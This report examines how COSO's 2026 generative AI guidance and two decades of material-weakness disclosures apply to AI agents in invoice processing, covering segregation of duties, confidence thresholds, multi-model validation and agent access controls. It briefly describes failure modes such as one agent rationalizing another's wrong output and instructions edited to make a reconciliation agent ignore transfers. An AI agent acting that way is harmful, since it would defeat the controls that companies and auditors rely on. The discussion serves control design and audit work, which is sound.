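A wrong setting does more damage when transaction processing is automated, because the system applies it to every item. COSO's list of risks includes misclassified transactions, unnoticed exceptions and "threshold creep", in which a company automates more by gradually loosening its limits. COSO wants companies to define by role who may post, document which duties conflict, and consider how someone could commit fraud by changing a setting. It also wants them to lock the settings, keep a full audit trail of unattended postings and periodically redo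 reconciliations by hand. The suggested metrics include how often people reverse or override the system's actions and how long exceptions wait.

In one of COSO's examples, a shared services center used generative AI to match sales and purchases between group companies. A wrong currency setting turned several matches into exceptions, and the month-end close ran two days late. The center then added an automatic check of exchange rates each morning. The delay made the error obvious, but a setting that passed bad matches could have gone unnoticed because it would not have created a queue of exceptions.

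In workflow orchestration, the agent also influences who does what. A faulty routing rule could send the pump invoice for approval to the buyer who ordered the pumps, combining two duties that the company meant to separate. COSO recommends that a process steward oversee the workflow, that the company simulate routing changes before using them, and that more than one party approve each change. Users should be able to see why the agent routed an item, and the company should count conflicts of duties. In COSO's example, a workflow sent control-testing papers to a junior employee because someone had mislabeled the employee's expertise. The steward added a second check for high-risk and SOX-related papers.

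COSO has no separate capability type for approving invoices. It evidently expects some automatic approval, since one of its measures for orchestration is the percentage of "auto-approved transactions within rules". But if the manufacturer treats approval as a judgment, COSO calls for a qualified reviewer for every material output. The manufacturer could therefore justify more or less human review of the same agent by choosing a different type.

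### Who answers for the agent

COSO does not define an agent's status within the framework, but its advice on six of the 17 principles gives a fairly clear picture.

Under principle 3, on structure and responsibility, each tool has a named owner who answers for its objectives, risks and controls and has the authority to change it. COSO also suggests a chart showing who is responsible for each part of the tool, such as its prompts (the written instructions to the model) and the data it retrieves. At the manufacturer, the head of accounts payable might own the approval agent while an IT employee maintains its prompts. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) adds that when one control uses several capabilities, the company must clearly define ownership before it can assess whether the control works. Otherwise the teams that handle reading, matching and posting could each assume that another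 team answers for a wrong payment.

COSO applies principle 4, on competence, to employees. It says most staff need to know which uses are acceptable and when to escalate a problem, engineers need training in secure prompting and change control, and managers need to be able to interpret performance figures. Under principle 12, COSO adds that companies may need to retrain people so that "competent personnel" perform control activities. COSO also lists "competence", without defining it, among the things to monitor in processes that use generative AI, but it mostly treats an agent's ability as a matter of measured accuracy.

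Under principle 5, on accountability, COSO recommends tying performance objectives to the results of generative AI and setting consequences for misuse or negligent oversight. It mentions performance reviews and retraining for employees who repeatedly violate controls. A company can switch off an agent, but it needs a person who can face these consequences.

For principle 10, which covers the choice of control activities, COSO advises requiring human corroboration in proportion to the risk. A company should consider how much damage an error could do, how fast the damage could spread and how hard the error would be to detect. The manufacturer might let a $90 invoice for gloves post automatically and check a sample of such invoices each month, but have a person examine the $48,000 invoice before payment. COSO sets no dollar limits. For areas of significant impact, it suggests separating the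 AI's assistance from the authoritative decision.

*AI for ICFR* (Elggren, Qiu and Norton, 2026), an article from the accounting firm Crowe, turns this idea into three tiers of human oversight. In the highest tier, which includes manual journal entries and fair value estimates, a person approves every output. In the middle tier, which includes reconciliations and accounts payable accruals, a person monitors the process and steps in on exceptions. In the lowest tier, which covers easily verified work such as data extraction, people set the limits and periodically review the output. The article reports that human-monitored agents are moving closer to financial processes but are not yet widely used there, because ownership and governance are harder to define.

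Under principle 11, on general controls over technology, COSO tells companies to apply the same access and change controls to models, prompts and related settings as to other IT assets. Companies should record the model version, prompts, outputs, parameters and plugins in enough detail for an investigation or audit. Changes should go through independent validation, which COSO says can be "human or automated".

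COSO thus treats an agent as technology that can carry out the steps of a control, while people own the control and answer for it. It doesn't say whether an agent can be "personnel". A company that follows the guide will have evidence of the control owner's competence and the agent's accuracy, but COSO doesn't say whether this evidence would satisfy the auditor's test of authority and competence.

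### Separating configuration from review

On segregation of duties, COSO says that whoever can configure an AI system should not also have "the authority to approve or review outputs". If the head of accounts payable can change an AI agent's prompt or matching threshold, someone else should review the invoices the agent passes.

The manufacturer originally divided the duties within each transaction, whereas COSO's rule separates control over the system from review of its results. This makes sense because a clerk who enters a false invoice affects one payment, but someone who adds "accept delivery notes without signatures" to the agent's prompt affects every later invoice without handling any of them. The robot guide had already separated developing a change from releasing it, and the 2026 rule extends that separation to reviewing the system's output.

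A company could satisfy this rule and still let one agent perform every duty on the pump invoice. For example, an IT employee could configure an agent that matches, approves, pays and posts, while an accountant who cannot change its settings reviews a sample of its work. Different people configure the agent and review its work, but no second person or agent checks most payments before they go out. If the company splits the work between a matching agent and an approving agent, the rule applies in the same way whether they are two copies of one model or two different models.

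COSO might not accept such an arrangement. It leaves segregation of duties in enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, the software companies use for purchasing and accounting, to existing guidance, which it says remains necessary. It also asks companies to assess conflicts created by an AI system's routing decisions. But the existing guidance mostly concerns conflicts between people or user accounts, and COSO doesn't explain when two agents count as separate parties, which is the main thing a company would need to know before letting one agent approve another's work.

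KPMG warns that an agent may rationalize another agent's wrong output, or unknowingly rely on it, because checking the other agent's work may fall outside its task. PwC's *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* recommends assessing segregation of duties across the whole transaction chain, including the combined actions of several agents. The manufacturer would then notice that its agents together control the pump purchase from order to payment, even if no single account has conflicting permissions.

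### When management relies on the output

Under COSO's working definition, management relies on an AI system when it depends on the system's outputs "as part of the evidence supporting an ICFR control's design or operating effectiveness".

Two examples illustrate the definition using journal entries, the records that post transactions to the ledger. In the first, management relies on AI because the AI matches entries to their supporting documents and management approves the posting using only its output. In the second, management does not rely on AI because the AI only suggests matches, and the control owner redoes the matching for all the items or a sample, then documents the review. Similarly, management is relying on AI if the finance manager approves the $48,000 invoice because the screen shows "matched", but not if the manager compares the order, receipt and invoice again.

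When a company relies on AI, COSO expects the evidence to meet the usual standards for internal control over financial reporting. Meeting them includes recording the prompt, configuration and model version, explaining clearly why the sample was chosen and how the company resolved exceptions, and keeping enough evidence to support the control. If the company does not rely on the AI, the evidence can be proportionately less extensive.

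The phrase "or a sample" makes this distinction less clear. Suppose the agent suggests matches for 300 invoices and gets three wrong, and the manager redoes ten matches chosen at random. Under COSO's second example this is non-reliance, but only the AI's output supports the other 290 approvals. The manager has about a 10 percent chance of picking any of the three errors. By COSO's definition, management depends on AI for most of these invoices, so it should keep the stronger evidence.

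The accounting firm BDO's *Artificial Intelligence* says COSO defines reliance as using AI outputs to perform a control "without sufficiently re-performing or independently validating the underlying activity". That condition is not in COSO's text, but it is useful because it makes the company ask whether ten invoices are enough. BDO also argues that IT general controls matter much more when a company relies on AI. Its auditors would check whether the company's regular reviews of user access cover agents, including those that connect to the ERP system without using its screens.

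An agent that approves invoices with no person involved goes further than COSO's reliance example, in which management still approves. The agent's output is the main evidence that the control operated, so the stronger evidence requirements should apply.

Some agents can do harm without producing evidence for any control. An agent that updates suppliers' bank details could redirect the $48,000 even if every later match and approval were correct. Uniqus covers this case by including an agent in the scope of ICFR if it changes relevant reference data or initiates, authorizes or records a transaction. A company should therefore not use COSO's definition of reliance as its only test of which agents matter.

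### The auto-posting example

In COSO's most detailed example of an agent acting alone, a reconciliation agent posts an item only if its confidence in the match exceeds a validated threshold and the item triggers no policy exception. Everything else goes to a queue, with enough context for a person to review it. To change the threshold, the company must get approval from more than one party, log evidence and sample later postings to confirm accuracy. It also monitors the model's behavior regularly.

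The pump manufacturer could handle invoices the same way. To validate a threshold, it might run the agent on 2,000 past invoices for which accountants have established the right answer. Suppose the company receives 300 invoices a day, each takes five minutes to review, and the test produces the following results.

| Confidence threshold | Posted automatically, of 2,000 | Wrong postings | Daily queue | Daily review time |
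|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 1 | 150 | 12.5 hours |
| 0.95 | 1,600 | 8 | 60 | 5 hours |
| 0.90 | 1,800 | 27 | 30 | 2.5 hours |

The manufacturer sets the minimum match score at 0.95. The agent reads "pump assemblies, two lots of 20", scores the match at 0.93 and sends the invoice to the queue with the order, the receipt and its explanation. A clerk checks the supplier's catalogue before anyone posts the invoice. The manufacturer should also hard-code its $25,000 dual-authorization limit as a policy exception, so that the $48,000 invoice would go to a person even if the agent scored it at 0.999.

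Six months later, the head of accounts payable proposes lowering the threshold to 0.90 to halve the queue. In the test set, this would raise the overall error rate among automatic postings from 0.5 to 1.5 percent, but 19 of the 200 added postings would be wrong, or almost one in ten. The people approving the change should see the error rate for the added postings. Sampling after the change should concentrate on invoices that scored between 0.90 and 0.95, because a sample from all postings would consist mostly of easy invoices that the agent already handled well.

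Multi-party approval helps because the person who wants a shorter queue cannot lower the threshold alone. However, COSO does not specify that the parties must be people. If a second agent could approve the change, the company would again have to decide whether that agent was a separate party.

The threshold also depends on what the score means. COSO warns that generative AI can be confidently wrong, and KPMG notes that companies will need to validate outputs such as confidence scores. If a vendor's update makes the model score everything slightly higher, more invoices will post automatically even though the threshold is the same. Under principle 9, on significant change, COSO asks companies to reassess changes, including those that vendors make, before they affect operations. The manufacturer would therefore need to run the 2,000 invoices through the new model before using it.

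COSO suggests that companies may have to redefine control failure for such systems, setting tolerances for accuracy, bias, data leakage and other qualities instead of using a single pass-or-fail test. A tolerance still has to relate to the financial statements. At the 0.95 threshold, the manufacturer would post about 1.2 wrong invoices a day, or 300 in a year of 250 working days. If all of them overstated costs, by an average of $6,700 each, the total would exceed the company's $2 million materiality level.

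### Five ways to check the system

COSO lists five methods of assurance, which companies can combine according to the risk, the purpose of the control and the complexity of the system. In human-in-the-loop review, people redo all of the AI's work or look at a risk-based sample of exceptions. Performance testing uses prepared cases, including unusual ones, to measure accuracy and completeness. Multi-model validation compares outputs across independent AI models or against a fixed algorithm. Data analytics monitoring checks outputs over time for anomalies and drift. Third-party validation uses an outside reviewer or certifier.

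Multi-model validation is the closest COSO comes to recommending that one AI system check another. The manufacturer could have a second model match the same invoices and send disagreements to a clerk. This would not catch an invoice that both models misread in the same way. COSO gives no test for whether models are independent, and using two vendors does not establish that the models' errors are independent. A fixed algorithm is a safer check for some errors. A program that multiplies 40 by $1,200 will not accept an invoice for $84,000 because of persuasive wording, although it cannot check whether the goods are the right pumps.

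COSO recommends comparing models to detect inconsistency, bias or drift. It does not say that agreement between two models can replace an approval that company policy requires from two people.

Cases in the guide show why several methods are useful together. In one, a system recorded expenses automatically from past invoice patterns, then missed a monthly expense when a supplier switched to quarterly billing. A month-end comparison of actual and expected figures caught the omission, though the close took longer and the company had to make an adjustment the next month. In another, a tool that extracted contract clauses worked well on clean PDFs but poorly on scanned faxes. Quarterly monitoring later found that a vendor's text-recognition update had made results worse, and the team restored the old version within 24 hours. COSO does not name the companies or give error rates, so the cases illustrate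 how the controls work but cannot show how often they succeed.

### What the guidance can settle

KPMG says the 2026 guide is neither a formally issued control framework nor an update to the 2013 one. COSO commissioned it to help companies apply the existing principles, and a disclaimer at the end describes its contents as general information. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* advises treating the guide as building on the framework, "not as a prescriptive rulebook", and adjusting human review and segregation of duties to the risk of each use. A company can therefore depart from the guide's advice without automatically having a deficiency, or follow every suggestion and still have a material weakness.

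EY's *COSO 2026 and the governance shift in AI-enabled decision-making* claims that COSO's guide "redefines internal control", whereas COSO says that generative AI leaves the framework's foundation unchanged. EY also says that companies must document AI-assisted judgments within the reporting period in which they rely on them. COSO asks for sufficient evidence but sets no such deadline. The deadline is still sensible, because a company may be unable to recreate a June decision in January if the vendor has retired the model.

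*Considering Recent COSO Guidance*, from the Tennessee Society of CPAs, argues that there is no independent way to verify a generative AI application's outputs within the application itself. This is a fair objection to letting an agent verify its own match, but most of COSO's five methods avoid the problem by using a person, a test set, another model or an outside reviewer.

The guide may have more influence in practice than its formal standing suggests. The accounting firm EisnerAmper expects external auditors to refer to it increasingly when they evaluate controls over AI. In October 2026, the American Institute of CPAs, one of COSO's five sponsors, issued its own practice aid for auditors. The aid advises them to determine early in an audit how much a company relies on AI in its financial reporting (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). Many companies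 may struggle to provide this information, since Deloitte cites figures showing that only 21 percent of organizations have a mature governance model for autonomous agents.

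## What twenty years of disclosed material weaknesses show

COSO's guides describe how companies should control new software. The best public evidence of which controls fail in practice is companies' own filings, because a listed company must disclose any material weakness it finds in its ICFR. Most of the disclosures that researchers have analyzed concern work done by people and conventional software, but they are still useful to a company that plans to use agents. Agents could relieve the staff shortages that caused some weaknesses, but the poor design or loose access that caused others would remain if agents took over the work.

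### How researchers count weaknesses

Ge and McVay built the first sample after SOX by searching annual reports for "material weakness" and "internal control", then adding cases that the trade publication Compliance Week had collected. They read each disclosure and found 493 separate deficiencies at 261 companies between August 2002 and November 2004. The largest group, 119, concerned particular accounts such as inventory. Another 82 concerned staff training and expertise, and 68 concerned accounting policies and closing the books. Segregation of duties and account reconciliation accounted for 45 each, and technology accounted for 14.

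Most later figures come from a database run by Audit Analytics, a research firm now owned by the software company Ideagen. Its analysts read the control reports in annual filings and mark which of 21 kinds of control problem contributed to an adverse conclusion. A single report can cite several. Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2023) counts 1,740 adverse management reports for fiscal 2022. Companies cited a lack of trained accounting personnel in 67.6 percent of them and segregation of duties in 57.8 percent. In the 257 adverse attestations auditors issued that year, IT problems were the most common, at 54.5 percent, and segregation of duties came fourth, at 39.3 percent.

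KPMG's *Trends in material weaknesses* (2025) draws on the same database, so it is not an independent check. KPMG examined 3,307 annual reports from companies with year-ends through June 30, 2025, and found 238 companies with material weaknesses. Of these, 98 percent cited missing or poor documentation, policies and procedures; 73 percent cited accounting personnel; and 58 percent cited IT, up from 31 percent in 2021. According to Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures*, personnel problems appeared in 83.6 percent of adverse management reports for fiscal 2025.

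Figures on segregation of duties are scarcer after 2022. KPMG's *Trends in material weaknesses* (2024) reports segregation of duties problems at 43 percent of companies with material weaknesses, up from 39 percent a year earlier. The 2025 edition lists segregation of duties among the five main themes but gives no percentage. It states that themes it doesn't single out moved by less than five percentage points, which implies a figure between about 38 and 48 percent. That range is approximate because KPMG later raised its count of companies with weaknesses in 2024 from 279 to 311.

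### Why the headline rates differ

KPMG's 238 companies are about 7 percent of its sample, whereas Audit Analytics found that 24.4 percent of management reports for fiscal 2022 were adverse. Company size explains most of the gap. The 24.4 percent figure combines two groups. Auditors gave adverse opinions to 7.6 percent of the roughly 3,400 companies that needed an attestation, and 39.9 percent of the roughly 3,700 companies without one reported that their controls were ineffective. KPMG doesn't explain why it has less than half as many reports as Audit Analytics, but its total and its 7 percent rate both resemble those of the companies with attestations. The difference between large and small companies persisted in fiscal 2025, when Ideagen reports an adverse rate of 3.8 percent for large accelerated filers and 37.3 percent for non-accelerated filers, the smallest companies.

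Special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), which are shells that raise money from investors to buy a private business, also affected the overall rate. Many SPACs had to correct how they accounted for debt and warrants, and in fiscal 2021 about 82 percent of SPACs and other shells reported ineffective controls. Excluding these companies lowers the overall adverse rate for fiscal 2022 from 24.4 to about 22 percent. Ideagen attributes about a third of the recent decline in adverse reports to the disappearance of SPACs. In fiscal 2025, 76 percent of adverse management reports came from companies repeating an adverse report, the highest share in twenty years. The rate fell mainly because newer companies stopped filing, and much less because companies repaired their controls.

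The figures for segregation of duties vary even more, because each source uses a different denominator. In the *Journal of Accountancy*, Scarborough and Taylor used Audit Analytics data on the first two years of section 404 reports. Accounting Today's *Material weaknesses in internal controls a decade after Sarbanes-Oxley* divided the number of times management cited segregation by the number of times it cited any cause.

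| Source | Period | Divided by | Share for segregation of duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and McVay | 2002–2004 | 493 deficiencies | 9% |
| Ge and McVay | 2002–2004 | 261 companies with a material weakness | 17% |
| Scarborough and Taylor | First year of section 404 | 598 companies with ineffective ICFR | 15.7% |
| Accounting Today | 2004–2011 | All causes cited by management | 11.5% |
| Audit Analytics | Fiscal 2022 | 1,740 adverse management reports | 57.8% |
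| Audit Analytics | Fiscal 2022 | 257 adverse auditor attestations | 39.3% |
| KPMG | 2024 | 279 companies with a material weakness | 43% |

Of all the larger companies that reported, 2.5 percent cited segregation of duties in the first year and about 3 percent did in fiscal 2022. The table shows a much larger increase, from 15.7 percent of adverse reports to 39.3 percent of adverse attestations, mostly because adverse reports were about twice as common in the first year.

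The categories also overlap. *SOX 404 Disclosures* (Whalen and Manyak, 2020), an earlier edition of the Audit Analytics review, gives the database's definitions. A clerk who handles both cash receipts and the bank reconciliation falls under segregation of duties. But if access to the accounting system gives employees conflicting duties, the analysts can record the problem under IT instead. The segregation figures therefore probably miss some conflicts of duties. Agents do all their work through system accounts, so the conflicts they create would mostly be the kind that can be recorded under IT.

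Even the top-ranked cause depends on which categories a table includes. Whalen and Manyak leave out the "generic" category of documentation, policies and procedures, which KPMG found at nearly every company. For fiscal 2019, they report that auditors most often cited the need for year-end adjustments. The 2023 edition ranks personnel first for the same year and does not include year-end adjustments in its top five.

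Audit Analytics' coding is fairly reliable but contains some errors. For *IT-Related Material Weaknesses In Internal Control*, Hermanson, Ivancevich and Ivancevich (2007) read the annual reports of 121 companies that the database listed as having IT weaknesses, and kept 109 in their sample. Some of the 12 they dropped had disclosed no IT weakness in their annual reports, and Audit Analytics agreed that it had miscoded four companies.

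### What the counts leave out

None of these percentages is a failure rate for a type of control. A failure rate depends on how many companies use the control and how often they perform it, and companies do not disclose either.

The number of companies that disclose a material weakness in a control doesn't show how often the control fails unless we also know how many companies use it. Suppose 5,000 companies reconcile their bank accounts monthly and 100 of them disclose a material weakness in doing so, while 500 companies calculate reserves in a spreadsheet and 50 disclose a weakness in that. Bank reconciliations would appear twice as often in the statistics, although they failed at only 2 percent of the companies that used them and the spreadsheet control failed at 10 percent. Any count of weaknesses at companies with agents will have the same problem, since ten disclosures about approval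 agents would be alarming if 50 companies used them but reassuring if 5,000 did.

Companies also fail to report many weaknesses. *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2011) studied companies that later corrected their financial statements and must have had weak controls when they made the original errors. Only 32.4 percent had reported a material weakness at the time, and the proportion fell over the years. Companies were less likely to report one if they were larger, needed outside capital or used one of the largest audit firms, and more likely if they were in poor financial health or had recently changed their auditor or management.

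Rice and Weber caution that their result may not apply to weaknesses that never lead to a restatement. Still, some of the difference between large and small companies may come from what they disclose as well as from how good their controls are. Global Compliance News' *Study disclosing internal control weaknesses may backfire* (2015) describes their later study, with Biyu Wu, of 659 companies that filed restatements between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Only 134, or 20 percent, had reported material weaknesses beforehand.

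Managers have reasons to stay quiet about material weaknesses. According to the American Accounting Association, a scholarly society and COSO sponsor, the later study found that when a restating company had disclosed its weaknesses in advance, an SEC action was about 6 percent more likely, class action lawsuits 5 to 10 percent more likely, and the departure of top managers 15 to 26 percent more likely. Disclosing a weakness makes it harder for executives to claim later that they didn't know about it. An executive who learns that the company's approval agent has been passing bad invoices would have the same incentive to stay quiet.

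### The controls that companies cite most

Within these limits, the disclosures show that the management review control is one of the designs that cause companies the most trouble. KPMG found weaknesses in financial close and reporting at 84 percent of the companies with material weaknesses, up from 71 percent a year earlier. The problem cited most often in that area was that management reviews lacked precision, timeliness or adequate oversight.

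A diligent review can still be too imprecise to catch a material error. Suppose the pump manufacturer buys $60 million of parts a year, or $5 million a month, and the finance manager investigates any month that differs from budget by more than 10 percent, or $500,000. An error of $400,000 a month would not prompt an investigation, but after five months it would total $2 million, which is material for the company.

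KPMG reports that a vast majority of companies with weaknesses in their systems had trouble managing user access. They gave people inappropriate rights, were slow to deal with the accounts of employees who had left, or did not review access properly. This problem is old. Hermanson and colleagues found 254 IT weaknesses at the 109 companies they studied, mostly from fiscal 2004, and 72 concerned access. They counted only 15 under segregation of duties because they put each weakness in a single category, and access problems that also broke segregation of duties usually went under access.

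Their examples show the damage that loose access can do. At Computer Network Technology, employees who should not have had access to inventory accounting could make erroneous entries there, which contributed to material misstatements. At the manufacturer Zoltek, some finance and IT staff had unrestricted access that allowed "creation, review, and processing of financial data without independent review and authorization" in areas including purchases, payroll and revenue. A single employee with that access at the pump manufacturer could have entered, approved and posted the $48,000 invoice, even if the organization chart assigned those steps to different people.

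Change management was the next largest named category in the IT study, with 32 weaknesses. Companies that gave details mostly said they had not properly authorized or tested changes to their systems. Fixed rules can also be badly designed from the start. For example, Warwick Valley Telephone disclosed that its ledger software let users post adjusting entries to closed accounting periods.

Failures in software can make the controls that people perform ineffective. In one disclosure that KPMG quotes, a company had a weakness in automated controls over data from outside processors. It then had to treat the automated controls in the affected systems as ineffective, along with the manual controls that relied on information from those systems. Even a manager's careful monthly comparison of figures is of little use if nobody can confirm that the figures are reliable.

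Companies cite reconciliations less often, although the frequency has risen again. Scarborough and Taylor found late or inadequate reconciliations at 13.9 percent of companies with ineffective controls in the first year and 4.5 percent in the second. KPMG's figure rose from 7 percent in 2021 to 11 percent in 2025. In one KPMG example, a company had not designed and maintained effective controls over the "review and execution of certain balance sheet account reconciliations". The problem may have been the person doing the reconciliation, the person checking it, or both.

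Finally, many companies have too few people to separate the duties they need to. At the insurer Annuity & Life Re, the director of information technology ran the computer network with the highest level of security access and also converted data from other insurers for the company's actuaries to use. A company in KPMG's 2024 edition disclosed inadequate segregation over the "preparation, approval and posting of manual journal entries". Such entries are risky because an accountant can use them to change the books without a matching order, receipt or invoice.

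These staffing problems can last for years. Ideagen's *Repeat adverse ICFR assessments* describes Elys Game Technology, an online betting company that filed 16 repeated adverse reports and cited both personnel and segregation of duties in 15 of them. According to Audit Analytics, only 15 percent of companies with an adverse report in fiscal 2021 reported effective controls a year later.

### The link to fraud

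Segregation of duties is supposed to deter fraud as well as catch mistakes. In *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2015) tested whether disclosed weaknesses predict undiscovered fraud. They collected 14,093 auditor opinions on ICFR from late 2004 through 2007, of which 1,488 were adverse. They then searched settled class actions and government enforcement cases for frauds revealed within the next three years.

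Fraud later emerged at 2.49 percent of companies with adverse opinions and 0.92 percent of a matched group of similar companies without them. Companies with adverse opinions were therefore about 2.7 times as likely to have a fraud emerge, although more than 97 percent of these opinions were not followed by one. Disclosing a weakness might itself prompt lawyers or regulators to investigate, which would produce the same pattern. But legal complaints mentioned the disclosed weakness in only three of the 36 frauds that followed adverse opinions, and the result held without those three.

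The American Accounting Association (2017) summarized the finding as adverse opinions preceding 36 of 127 frauds, or almost 30 percent. That figure may be too high. One fraud can follow several annual opinions, so the 127 frauds correspond to 225 opinions, and the calculations in the 2015 draft suggest that the 36 are also opinions. If so, 16 percent of the opinions that preceded fraud were adverse, compared with about 11 percent of all opinions in the sample. Adverse opinions would still be associated with fraud, but an investor who relied on them as a warning would have missed most of the frauds.

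Donelson and colleagues separated weaknesses that affect the whole company, such as a lack of accounting expertise or misconduct by senior managers, from those limited to a particular process or account, and found that only the company-wide weaknesses predicted fraud. Their list of company-wide weaknesses includes problems with journal entries and subsidiaries but omits segregation of duties and IT. Of 27 frauds already under way when the auditor issued an adverse opinion, only five were in the area of a disclosed weakness. The published version of the paper reaches the same conclusion about company-wide controls.

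This is probably because senior executives are usually involved in this kind of fraud, and they can override controls that a clerk must follow. The chief executive or the chief financial officer was named in 115 of the 127 cases. Splitting invoice work among several agents would do little to stop a chief financial officer who orders a false entry. However, the study covers false financial reporting, so it cannot show how well segregation prevents an employee from stealing $48,000.

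### What agents could relieve and what they would inherit

The published statistics cannot show how many material weaknesses AI has caused. Neither the definitions that Whalen and Manyak list nor KPMG's themes include a category for AI. If an agent approved invoices without proper authority, the weakness would probably appear under IT, documentation or segregation of duties, and a researcher would have to read the disclosure to learn that an agent was involved. In its 2025 study, KPMG offers its own explanation of how AI contributes to the trends, arguing that upgrading systems to support AI strains lean accounting teams and that heavier use of AI requires more technical knowledge of controls.

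The older disclosures nevertheless suggest where agents would help. The left column below lists problems caused mainly by a lack of time or staff, and the right column lists related problems that faster work would not fix.

| Weaknesses that more capacity could relieve | Weaknesses that agents would inherit or worsen |
|---|---|
| Staff finish reconciliations late or skip them | Reconciliations rely on incomplete or incorrect data |
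| Managers start their reviews late because the books close late | Managers don't know enough to challenge the figures |
| Nobody has time to check access rights or close old accounts | Users have broader rights than their work requires |
| Staff do not test system changes fully | People or vendors make changes without authorization |
| Staff perform a control but keep no record | The company has no policy for an unusual transaction |
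| One clerk holds several duties because there is nobody else | One person controls every account that performs those duties |

More capacity can sometimes also fix a poor design. If an agent examined each variance first, the pump manufacturer could lower its review threshold from 10 percent to 2 percent, or $100,000 a month, which is low enough to flag the $400,000 error. The finance manager would still have to recognize a bad explanation. If the agent attributes the increase to higher steel prices, someone should check what the company paid for steel.

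Agents could help with only some of the weaknesses in the personnel category, which is the largest apart from documentation. Some companies have too few people to do routine work, and agents could take over much of it. Others lack expertise. One disclosure in KPMG's study describes "insufficient technical accounting resources", meaning that the company lacked people with enough knowledge and training to analyze and record its transactions properly. An agent could draft an analysis of a complicated sales contract, and the draft might be better than any the staff could write. But management has to decide whether to rely on it, and has no good way to do so if nobody at the company understands the accounting. The statistics do not separate shortages of staff from shortages of knowledge, so the 73 percent that KPMG reports for personnel is not the share of companies that agents would help.

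Access problems are more likely to get worse at first. KPMG attributes the rise in IT weaknesses partly to the growing number of systems that matter to financial reporting. Every agent adds an account with permissions that someone has to approve, review and remove, and the companies in these disclosures often failed to do this for employees. An agent could prepare the access review by listing every account whose owner has left, but that would not solve the problem if the person who approves the list can also give the agent new rights.

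Agents could also make failures spread further. If one agent extracts the data that the match, the accruals and the monthly review all use, an error by that agent could undermine all three. The company whose processor data were unreliable had this problem with conventional software.

### Would agents let small companies segregate their duties?

The most attractive argument for agents is that they would let small companies separate duties they have never had the staff to separate. The disclosures give this some support. In fiscal 2022, companies without an auditor attestation cited segregation of duties in 61.1 percent of their adverse reports. These roughly 900 companies made up nearly one in four of all companies without an attestation. Among companies with one, the share was about 3 percent. Audit Analytics links the two most common causes, noting that a lack of accounting personnel can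 prevent proper segregation. KPMG (2024) makes a similar point about IT systems, where a company with too few people may struggle to separate duties, which lets managers bypass controls.

Cost also helps explain why these weaknesses last. In January 2019, the SEC fined four companies that had reported ineffective controls for seven to ten consecutive years. The penalties ranged from $35,000 to $200,000, according to Whalen and Manyak. Even the largest, spread over seven years, is less than $29,000 a year, probably less than the company would have paid another accountant. If agents could do the work for a few thousand dollars, more companies might find it worthwhile to fix their controls.

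Other evidence suggests that headcount is only part of the problem. Ge and McVay divided their companies into five groups by market value and found that each group had between 18 and 20.5 percent of the segregation weaknesses, while the smallest companies had 26.5 percent of the training weaknesses. They also noted that poor segregation was not always associated with too few accounting staff. Their evidence is limited because it covers only 39 segregation weaknesses and compares only companies that had already disclosed a problem. Still, it is hard to blame staffing alone when auditors cited segregation in 39.3 percent of adverse attestations in fiscal 2022, because companies with auditor attestations are generally larger.

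Cooley PubCo (2021) relays Audit Analytics' warning that companies that reduce their workforce can have trouble segregating duties. The pandemic was a rough test of this. Among companies without an attestation, the share of adverse reports that cited segregation fell from 75.1 percent in fiscal 2019 to 69.3 percent in fiscal 2020. A rule change in April 2020 moved some larger companies into this group, which may have hidden an increase, but the workforce cuts did not produce an obvious surge.

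Agents could bring only some small companies to an effective report by fixing segregation alone. In fiscal 2022, 70 percent of the adverse reports from companies without an attestation cited personnel, so at most 30 percent cited segregation without also citing personnel. If agents had solved every segregation problem, and if that 30 percent had no other weakness, the group's adverse rate would have fallen from 39.9 to about 28 percent. The true improvement would have been smaller, since many companies cite several causes. Most of the companies with adverse reports could report that their controls work only if agents also made up for missing expertise.

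Whether agents would provide real segregation depends on who controls them. A pump distributor might have one bookkeeper who enters invoices, pays them and reconciles the bank account. Suppose the company assigns invoice matching to one agent and reconciliation to another. If the bookkeeper can edit both agents' instructions, the bookkeeper could tell the reconciliation agent to ignore transfers to a particular account. The bookkeeper would still control every duty, even though the access records would list two additional users.

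Giving the chief financial officer control of both agents would protect the company from the bookkeeper but not from the chief financial officer. Of the 127 fraud cases that Donelson and colleagues collected, 108 named the company's chief financial officer. A better arrangement would put the reconciliation agent under an outside accountant or a member of the audit committee. The agent could compare the bank statement with the ledger each working day and send any differences directly to that person, and nobody in the finance department could change its instructions. If it found two differences a day and each took five minutes to resolve, that person would need less than an hour a week. The company would gain a separation of duties that it could not previously afford, because the agent would do the daily comparison and the independent person would only have to resolve the differences.

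Some small companies may not have a suitable outsider. In fiscal 2022, 17.1 percent of the adverse reports from companies without an attestation cited an ineffective or missing audit committee. Companies without an attestation also have no auditor who must test whether their agents are separate in practice. The SEC's proposal to narrow the attestation requirement would exempt many more companies from that test.

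## An invoice process divided among several agents

The pump manufacturer could try to keep its duties separate by giving each one to a different agent. KPMG describes such a workflow for the three-way match. An orchestrator assigns specialist agents to match the documents, research discrepancies and message suppliers, then routes the resolved invoice for final approval. The company sets business rules, but the orchestrator can change its approach as it goes, and the agents may share a memory.

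KPMG's example stops at approval. Suppose the manufacturer adds a payment agent and runs the process across three systems: the purchasing system, which holds orders, receipts, invoices and supplier records; the ledger; and the bank's payment portal. When the $48,000 invoice arrives by email, the orchestrator sends it to the matching agent, which compares it with the order and the receipt and later posts it to the ledger. The supplier agent writes to the supplier about any mismatch and also sets up new suppliers. The approval agent approves matched invoices of up to $25,000 and sends larger ones to the finance manager and the controller. The payment agent makes the transfer through the bank portal. At month-end, the second accountant still reconciles the bank account.

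### The duties matrix

The table shows which duties each party performs, which it can tell an agent to perform, and which it can influence by editing an agent's settings. "Create supplier" includes changing a supplier's bank details, because both determine where money can go. The manufacturer treats any two duties in the same row as a conflict.

| Party | Create supplier | Approve | Pay | Post | Reconcile | Conflict |
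|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching agent | – | – | – | Performs | – | None |
| Supplier agent | Performs | – | – | – | – | None |
| Approval agent | – | Up to $25,000 | – | – | – | None |
| Payment agent | Can edit bank details | – | Performs | – | – | **Create and pay** |
| Orchestrator | Instructs | Instructs | Instructs | Instructs | – | **Four duties** |
| IT administrator | Configures | Configures | Configures | Configures | – | **Four duties** |
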